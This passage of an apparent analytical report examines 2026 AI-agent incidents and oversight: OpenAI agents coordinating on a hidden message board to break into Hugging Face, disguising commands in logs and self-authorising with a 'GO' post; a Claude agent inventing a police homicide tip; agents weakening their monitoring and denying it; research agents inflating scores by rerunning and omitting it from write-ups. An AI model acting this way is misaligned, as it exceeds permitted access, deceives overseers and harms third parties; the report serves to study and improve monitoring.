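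Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to AI models that sort the company's security alerts and connected several signals. The company did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident, while investigating a 19 July alert about a separate attack by its agents on its own network. Staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied it had already done so, because somebody had used them in the attack on Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is generous, since the alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face and concerned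 a different attack.

### Unrecorded, unread or not acted on

Supervision can fail because nothing recorded the activity, because nobody looked at the record, or because somebody looked but could not or did not stop the activity. Sensors help only with missing records. Unread records require more readers or better sorting, and failures to act require clearer authority to intervene.

Missing records played little part in this incident. OpenAI had kept enough for Wijk and colleagues to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. But some records were unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found that an agent had disguised one command as another. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders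 and monitors. Sentry's separate record of which programs ran could help when transcripts are unreliable.

OpenAI's failure to read its records explains much more. Most recent models write out their reasoning as they work, in text called a chain of thought. OpenAI had automated monitors that read this text, but did not run them on these evaluations. The agents described the attack in writing as it happened, but the descriptions sat unread in storage. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

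Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. According to noze, several of its security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts had too low a priority, and nobody connected them while it was happening. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding it.

The failure to act is the best documented of the three and the most troubling, because it came first. The internal team that saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May had the main facts more than six weeks before the breach. On 27 June the on-call staff found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. Eight days later, the leaders of incident detection and response still did not grasp that the message board existed or why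 it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes both episodes as missed warnings, and OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like normal progress. To recognize the problem, the staff would have needed to know which hacking the test allowed and that the agents should not have been in contact with each other.

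It is also unclear who could have overruled them. The report says they "advised" against a stop, but doesn't name who received that advice or who approved the restart on 7 July. The researchers who launched the evaluations could presumably have ended them, but they got no warning.

### Was there a switch that nobody pressed?

*The kill switch that never got pressed* (Olivier, 2026) argues that OpenAI's account gave no sign of an automatic switch that could have stopped the agents mid-run. Cerbos, a vendor of access-control software, published the article the day after OpenAI's admission. Its headline makes a different claim, that there was a kill switch and it was never pressed.

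The later technical report partly supports both versions. People could stop evaluations by hand, since the on-call staff considered doing so in June and responders did it on 19 July. OpenAI is only now developing tools to find and halt every evaluation of a given kind across the company, so the manual stop was probably slow and incomplete. A manual stop was available on 27 June and nobody used it, but there is no evidence that anyone declined to use a ready automatic switch in July.

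Olivier also wrote that the "signal layer" had worked at both companies. The August report contradicts this for OpenAI, whose monitoring raised no alarm about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

### What automatic quarantine could have changed

Justin Boitano's claim that Nvidia's platform could have stopped the breach is reasonable given the timeline. The agents were using the internet without permission, which a monitor could have detected by checking their connections against a list of approved addresses. A monitor that blocked the first forbidden connection on 8 July would have acted more than three days before the agents got anything out of Hugging Face's servers.

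The monitor's position would have mattered, however. The agents reached the internet through an internal server they had permission to use, so a monitor that checked only whether an agent was talking to an approved server would have let the request through. OpenAI would also have needed to monitor that server's outgoing connections, with a rule strict enough to distinguish software downloads from all other traffic. Somebody would have had to anticipate the problem or learn about it from the team that had seen it in May.

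The message board is a harder case. The agents built the first one with login details that OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. Leaving notes was an error within permission unless OpenAI's policy specifically prohibited it. But agents also used that first board to share ways to reach the internet.

Automatic quarantine would have had one clear advantage on 27 June, because nobody on call could have talked themselves out of it. But a rule that quarantined every agent that probed a network might have interrupted ExploitGym constantly, and the researchers would have had a strong reason to ask for an exception.

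The restart in July is a bigger problem for Boitano's claim. Responders took the compromised server offline on 5 July, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the flaw they had found. OpenAI had about two days to investigate during this quarantine but did not learn the most important fact. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again by another route. A faster stop in June or July might have had the same result if the people who approved the restart had still known as little about the message board.

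Responding within milliseconds would have made little difference to OpenAI, which had days to act. Hugging Face had less time, because its attackers went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. Isolating a single machine might therefore only have delayed it. According to noze, the last recorded action came after the security team cut network access altogether.

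The strongest evidence for automation supports using it to read agents' reasoning rather than to stop them. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the monitors better at finding this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result doesn't show how well they would have worked in early July. The security team would also still have had to decide that the alert was serious.

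### Whether a person watching could have understood

Nobody could have read everything the agents produced. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them sent the 70,000 messages and files in just over five days. That averages more than nine a minute, not counting the much longer transcripts. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, but still had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the roughly 17,600 actions taken against it.

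However, a person watching the agents did not need to read everything to know that something was wrong, because the agents' reasoning was often blunt. Some agents refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly infrastructure hacking", which a reader without training in computer security could have understood.

Sampling transcripts might have been enough. For example, if OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and 1,200 of them had used the message board, a random sample of 50 finished transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one agent from the board. The transcripts were extremely long, so a reader would have needed help finding the relevant passage, but a small team with search tools could have done it.

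Before July, people at OpenAI had understood important pieces of the problem without reading nearly this much. They did not see what the pieces implied together, or pass them to someone who did. More staff watching screens would not necessarily have fixed this.

### An approval with no person behind it

In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, the security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, argues that the incident shows companies have to define and build human approval in a way that "actually involves a human". He is partly concerned that companies give agents accounts that look much like employees' accounts, so an agent that can create more of them could appear to be the human approver. TechTarget cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities and tried, but failed, to persuade a person to approve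 malicious code.

Two details in OpenAI's account make Garcia's worry seem more plausible. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, during the clean-up. During the attack, one agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it had identified this as outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, so the agents had in effect set up an approval step without a human.

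Garcia suggests that companies may need to verify that a real person is present, for example with a thumbprint or a physical security key. This would stop one agent from approving another's request, provided the system was built to require the check. It would not have helped on 27 June, because humans were reviewing the alert. A useful definition also has to cover what the reviewer must know and when they must refuse. Garcia considers overwhelmed reviewers a bigger threat to ordinary companies than agents that impersonate reviewers.

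### What the companies changed

OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its test environments and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

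In June, the staff had just confirmed that the activity was real, but they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the last of the new rules, they would have needed a conclusive reason to let it continue. The rule could still fail if responders dismiss an alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test. OpenAI is therefore also writing down which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised contact between agents, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

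OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. This moves it closer to Nvidia's position on stopping agents, though people would still decide whether to restart them.

Hugging Face closed the paths the agents had used, replaced the affected passwords and promised that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage may be important, because the agents broke in on a Saturday and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends too. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but on Sunday 19 July OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for OpenAI's own security monitoring sensors.

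## Claude's false police tip: an error found two months later

Late on Saturday 18 July 2026, an AI agent that Anthropic was testing filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote about a real killing. It claimed to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The agent had made this up. Anthropic later noted that the page did not even describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

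For more than two months, neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip. The agent was visiting a public website, as Anthropic had asked it to, and it used a form that the police invite anyone to use. It had not escaped from anything, unlike the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face a week earlier.

### The task and the instructions

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which the company also sells to businesses and developers. Anthropic had given it access to live websites and the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes this case and several others.

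Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". These were behavioural controls in Nvidia's sense. A program could have enforced some of them, because it can recognise a login page or a checkout. It would have had more trouble judging what was "destructive", a word Anthropic probably meant to cover actions like deleting records, not inventing a witness.

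The agent left the form's name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). That fits the ban on entering personal data, although nobody has shown that the ban was the reason. The empty fields also made the tip harder to expose, because a detective who took it seriously would have had no one to call and no quick way to find out that the witness did not exist.

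The tip is also hard to judge because the agent had invented its own task. In the invoice example, the company wants to pay its suppliers what it owes them, so a reviewer can ask whether a payment serves that purpose. Nobody wanted a murder tip, but a monitor that compared the agent's action with its task might well have found that they matched. The tip was an error within permission, and the permission had so little purpose behind it that a reviewer would have had little to judge the tip against.

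According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. This does not explain the tip well, since nothing seems to have blocked the agent. It better fits the other cases, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. Each of these cases involved a barrier, so a well-placed monitor could have looked for Claude crossing it.

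### Seventy-two days, then nine

Time to detection is how long it takes someone responsible for an agent to find out about something it did, and time to disclosure is how long they then take to tell those affected. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, by coincidence the day Nvidia announced Sentry, and told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days and disclosure another nine.

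News coverage mixed up the two delays. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), from a machine-run site that audits reporting, found that "81 days" and "nine days" were both correct but counted from different starting points. It also found that the police statement attributes the date of discovery to Anthropic, so the split between the two delays depends on the company's own account.

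The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In a statement quoted by Fortune, they referred to "real victims, grieving families and investigators" and said technology companies were responsible for keeping false information away from law enforcement. Most of the delay came before the tip was detected.

Nobody in Philadelphia could have done much to shorten the two-month delay. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the notification email also went to spam. The spam filter protected the investigation better than anything Anthropic had in place, but it also removed the most likely way to discover the error early, which was a detective asking where the tip had come from.

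The delay at Anthropic came largely from the order in which reviewers searched the transcripts. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, in which Anthropic had meant to disable internet access. The review then widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those where Anthropic had deliberately allowed access. Reviewers first looked for incidents as severe as the break-ins the company had already disclosed, found none, and only then searched for milder ones.

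The search put other kinds of tests and incidents first, so the false tip took longer to find. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the break-ins "from an alignment and security perspective", which is reasonable if the worry is an agent that defeats security measures. A homicide detective might well rank them differently. Somebody had to choose a measure of severity before the search could start, and that choice probably affected the 72-day delay more than software speed did.

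The nine days are harder to assess. Anthropic had several agencies to notify, and it also briefed the White House. But it could not have known that the tip was in a spam folder, because the police established this only after they heard from the company. For all Anthropic knew on 28 September, a detective was looking for the person in the tip. An early telephone call would have taken little effort. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) relays the company's assessment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is true of the tip, largely because a spam filter outside Anthropic's control caught it.

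### What a network monitor would have seen

The agent's browser loaded a page and then sent back a message of about 30 words, much like the one a browser sends when someone posts a comment or signs up for a newsletter. The destination was a legitimate public website, and the message contained no stolen password or malicious code.

A list of approved addresses might have caught OpenAI's agents as they tried to reach the internet, but it is of little use in a test that sends an agent to random pages. Any list broad enough for the test would have allowed the police site unless somebody had specifically excluded it. Stopping the agent soon after it sent the message would not have helped either, because that single message was the entire error.

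Even if the monitor could hold and read the message, as Sentry's proxy can, it could not identify it as false by looking for forbidden words. A real witness could properly send the same 30 words, which were false here because an AI model had written them. A second AI model could probably recognize this if it knew that the sender was an agent in a test, since such an agent cannot have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. That makes the tip easier to check than the invoice for the missing chairs, which required somebody to look in the warehouse.

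But such a monitor has to target the right behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier, introduced after the tip, that checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible design, but the tip fell outside its scope, since the agent was not trying to escape and was meant to have internet access.

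According to Rijo, Anthropic has since built more tools, which it says blocked every case in the October report. The result is encouraging, but as with OpenAI's test of its improved monitors, the company already knew what the tools had to catch. A fuller test would also count how many harmless forms the tools block.

Anybody asked to approve the message before it was sent would have refused at a glance, even without any training in software. But the test consisted of automated visits to random pages, and nobody was watching.

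Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would not have been a good substitute. Sampling could have worked on OpenAI's message board because so many agents had used the board. Anthropic has not published how often Claude submitted forms like this one, but suppose it happened once in 10,000 runs. A reviewer who picked 50 transcripts at random would have had a one in 200 chance of including the tip, and would have needed to read 9,500 for a 95% chance. Finding rare errors requires searching the whole record, and whoever designs the search needs some idea of what to look for.

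### What a stricter policy could have done

The simplest rule would have let the agent read pages but send nothing. Browsers mostly use GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit forms. A monitor that can read the traffic can block every POST request, which would very probably have stopped the tip. This rule is crude, because many sites use POST for harmless purposes such as searches, and some accept information through GET. It would therefore block some useful actions and miss a few bad ones. But a crude rule would have been acceptable in the evaluation, because a failed practice task on a random webpage would have harmed nobody.

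Anthropic could instead have barred the agent from sensitive websites. Somebody would then have had to list them, perhaps starting with police forces, courts and emergency services, and would almost certainly have missed some.

Adding "do not submit forms" to the instructions would have been weaker than either rule. Fortune mentions a separate case in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) identifies them as visa forms. An agent may submit a form even when it is supposed to stop, but blocking the request prevents the form from being sent.

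In October Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This kind of containment would have worked better against the police tip than human review. An employee reading the transcript the next morning would have been too late to stop the submission, whereas switching off the connection would have blocked it without anyone having to foresee a murder-tip form, read the message or recognise the lie. The case counts against the view that only human checking helps. It also fits badly with Davies's diagnosis that agents go wrong because the loop runs too long without returning to a person, since one bad step was enough.

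Anthropic had deliberately turned on internet access in some of these tests to grade Claude on real-world tasks. It could replace some of that access with copies of websites whose forms don't send anything. A copy of the police site would have revealed the same false tip without sending it to anyone. But copies go out of date and leave out much of what makes the live web difficult, so some faults might appear only after customers start using the model.

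Many customers cannot adopt the same remedy because they want agents to fill in forms on live sites. Anthropic has acknowledged that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer, according to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. A business that gives an agent a browser has to allow some submissions, so it needs software or a person to tell the good ones from the bad.

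### How long other incidents took

The two-month delay in discovering the false tip was not unusually long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI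 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

| Case | Agent acted | Company found out | Company told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Anthropic, access to an outside system | January | August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | Between June and September | September |
| OpenAI, two cases of weakened monitoring | Recently, as of 20 October | By 20 October | 20 October |

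Australia learned of the Medicare breach two to four months after it happened, about as long as the police waited. The dates don't show how much of that delay came before OpenAI found the breach and how much came after, and the right remedy depends on this. If OpenAI found the breach quickly but didn't report it, a stricter duty to report was needed, and better monitors would not have shortened the delay. If OpenAI didn't find it until September, a duty to report could not have led to an earlier disclosure.

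The October cases raise a different worry because they concern the monitoring equipment itself. If an agent weakens it, people may take longer to find whatever the agent does next. One of the two agents also falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Nvidia's argument for a separate chip is strongest in these cases, provided nobody has given the agent the credentials to manage that chip too.

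OpenAI has been publishing such cases in batches. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), it disclosed six in September and had disclosed 19 in total by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The public therefore learned of most of them at least two months after they happened. The people affected may have known sooner, since a company can warn them privately long before it publishes anything.

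### Tens of thousands of incidents

The published cases are a small fraction of what the companies have found. In late September, Bomey described tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating. The figure comes from unnamed sources and is too vague to measure danger, but it gives a rough idea of the workload. If there were 30,000 incidents and each took two hours to understand, the work would occupy 30 people for about a year, not counting follow-up such as calling a police department.

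Those are only the incidents that somebody or something had already flagged. After discovering the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read them. In after-the-fact review on this scale, software does nearly all the reading and people see what it selects.

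The selection can go wrong in two ways, and Anthropic ran into at least one of them. Its original search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company noticed the gap only while assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator. The later, much larger search reported no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. It covered many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, so it may have included the transcript of the police tip. If so, the search passed over the tip but was still correct by its own standard, because its purpose was to find more serious incidents.

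Stan reports that the White House now requires disclosure. Such a rule could have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the error and its call to Philadelphia, but not the 72 days before the discovery. It also gives companies some reason not to search their old transcripts too hard, since they have to report only what they find.

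## Research done by agents: what expert reviewers found

Anyone who read the false police tip and knew an AI model had written it could have seen what was wrong with it, but research is harder to judge. A paper can be honest and well documented, and its author can have kept to every limit on access, but the main conclusion may still not follow from the experiments. In two studies from 2026, agents did their own research and experts checked the results.

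### Two questions with unpublished answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up. Those researchers wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

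One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data stop resembling the old, and a useful alarm has to ignore harmless changes.

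Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for graphics chips and full web access. The engineering went better than expected. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents repaired their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault that needed a human was a bug in the harness.

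The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1.

### Why the reviewers said no

For the alarm, the agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model. None worked, and it concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". He added that the signals it tried do fail in his experience, so the agent's experiments were right but did not support its conclusion. There were two conflicting descriptions of the alarm that the agent recommended instead. Nguyen recognised one as an existing method and the other as part of a different existing method. A reviewer who did not know the earlier work could easily have mistaken the alarm for a new idea.

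David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found a different flaw in the personality paper. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured success mainly by counting words from a list typical of that trait. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words even if nothing deeper about it has changed. Africa also thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand, and noted that the results did not hold up when it later tested ten.

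Neither reviewer accused the agents of cheating. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and Nguyen praised the frankness about limitations. A reviewer checking only for deception would have passed the work in both cases.

The agents did break some instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, and the agent working on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A program can count pages and hours, and stricter enforcement would have helped a little, but it would not have fixed the circular measurement or the poor quality of the agent's exploration.

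### What the judgement cost

Nguyen and Africa had each spent months on the question they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues estimate that grading of this depth takes an expert days. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that their team also spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs to find out why the papers had failed. If a company's agents turned out 100 such papers a week and each took an expert two days, the company would need 40 full-time reviewers with the right expertise, and more if limited attention slowed them down. Rejecting a paper takes less work than accepting it, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject it, while a reviewer who accepts it has to be satisfied with all of its main parts.

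Expert judgement is not very consistent either. NeurIPS, the conference to which the human authors had submitted their papers, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues used the original authors as reviewers partly to avoid this inconsistency.

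That choice brought its own bias, because the reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers and had already answered the same questions their own way. Africa wrote in his notes that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's, a comment he said he would leave out of a formal review. Another expert might not have minded. But the circular measurement and the unsupported leap are faults no matter who reviews the papers. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge them.

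Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate on self-improving AI, and their team doubts that runaway self-improvement will soon produce superintelligence. A repeat of the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different harness, had much the same weaknesses, so it is less likely that one model or harness caused them.

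### How Epoch AI found the inflated results

The research group Epoch AI set a task with a numerical score, which should be easier to check. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of training language models further after their initial training (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. Many training methods give a model only one score per attempt. SDPO, which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced, also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed.

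On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over an existing baseline, but its method slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only improvements that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves chance, so this makes a useless method look good. If such a method's score has a standard deviation of one point across runs, an agent that reports the best of ten runs will appear, on average, to have gained about one and a half points.

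The researchers discovered this by comparing the write-ups with the transcripts of the agents' work. In the transcripts, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The transcripts also showed that both agents had built on existing methods that the write-ups barely acknowledged. Most of what the write-ups said was accurate, so a reader without the transcripts would have had trouble finding the problem.

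A program could have removed the inflation by retraining each finished method many times and averaging the scores, if somebody had thought of the trick beforehand. The program would not have corrected the claims of novelty.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI had finished. The SDPO paper was probably in their training data, so their task was closer to implementing a known idea than inventing one. Neither fully solved it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial, uncredited copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty.

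These results may not last. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In November, however, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models, including the newest, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on its own work tasks.

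A quick human check can also make things worse. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming solutions that automatic graders had marked as cheating. Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that peralice suspected the graders were faulty. On a closer look, peralice found that the graders were right, because the numbers in the explanations differed in important ways from those in the code. The post is tentative and reports a couple of days' work.

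### What a hardware monitor would have recorded

Checking that work stayed within limits means comparing each action with a rule written beforehand, while checking that the work is right requires comparing the result with the question and with whatever else is known about the subject. Sol and Fable 5 had permission to start training runs, so a network monitor would not have flagged another one.

Neither study used Nvidia's Sentry. Judging by its published design, it could have recorded most of the activity if the agents had run on servers it covered.

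| What people found | What a monitor could have recorded | What the judgement required |
|---|---|---|
| Sol and Fable 5 repeated runs to get lucky scores | A series of permitted training runs | Seeing that the repeats tested nothing new, and reading the write-up |
| GPT-6 Astra used SDPO without credit | A search for "SDPO" in the code it was given | Knowing what SDPO was and who had invented it |
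| The alarm paper drew too broad a conclusion | Completed experiments and a finished document | Understanding what a few failures can prove |
| The personality paper used a circular measure | A program that counted words | Noticing that the training text and the word list overlapped |
| One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents saved an access token with its code | The token in a file | Very little, since software can search for tokens |

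Only the token resembles a boundary crossing, and a machine could have dealt with it alone. In the other cases, the record shows what the agent did but not how good the work was. It could still be very useful to the reviewer who has to judge that. With a tamper-evident list of every training run, a reviewer could count the repeats and compare the total with the write-up, even if the agent had falsified its own log. Sentry's models that read an agent's messages might also have flagged the remark about fishing. The reviewer would then have known where to look, but would still have had to work out how much of the gain was real.

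### Proofs that a program can check

A program can judge correctness cheaply and consistently when people can fix a measure of success in advance. But an agent may satisfy the measure without doing the work. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's score depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

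Mathematical proof is a much stronger counter-example. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. An author can leave a gap or add an extra assumption, but Lean can list both. The kernel could have a bug, so cautious users can run a second checker written by someone else. For a proof of many thousands of lines, this is better than human refereeing, because the program checks every step and gives the same result each time.

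Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers start at zero, so if the person who writes out the theorem forgets the word "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would then accept a one-line disproof that is valid but irrelevant to Fermat's problem. Contradictory assumptions in a theorem are harder to notice. Anything follows from them, so Lean will accept a proof of a result that never applies to anything.

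When Lean checks a proof, a mathematician does not need to read it and only has to check the statement. This often takes minutes, although the definitions behind the statement may take longer. Reviewers cannot divide the work this way for the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, because nobody has a formal definition of a personality trait that Lean could use. For Epoch AI's task, a program could do part of the work by computing the training scores, but people had to decide which runs counted and whether the method was new.

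## Approval prompts: what happens when people must check everything

The experts spent days grading each of the agents' research papers. A programmer usually spends a few seconds on a coding agent's permission request, and may get dozens or even hundreds of requests a day. This is a very strict form of human approval, because the command does not run until the programmer says yes, but how much it protects depends on whether the programmer reads the request.

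### The prompt, and why people stop reading it

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes commands to run on the programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running most of them. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands). It shows a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command itself, "npm test", and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can refuse the command, approve it, approve it and stop similar questions in future, or approve it and hand later decisions to an automatic check. The last two options make later prompts rarer.

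This example is easy to judge, but many are not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, mentions the command "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. The prompt does not show that code, so someone could read all of it and still not know what they were approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the prompts people see most often, which show a raw command on one line, are also among the least informative. Prompts to approve a file edit or a whole plan show much more.

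Approval fatigue can lead a sensible person to click yes without reading. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve 100 commands a day, and one command in a thousand is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous one about every two working weeks. In between, careful reading never changes the answer, and every pause delays work the user wants finished. Automation bias makes the problem worse, because the agent that proposes the command can also write the reassuring description above it.

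In a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts go away. The sample is small, but the damage reports show a similar pattern. In 80 of the 290 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

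A long run of approvals is poor evidence that somebody trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make approval decisions, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Its participants also complained of agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. A better permission system would not have helped much with this problem.

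### Anthropic's planted command

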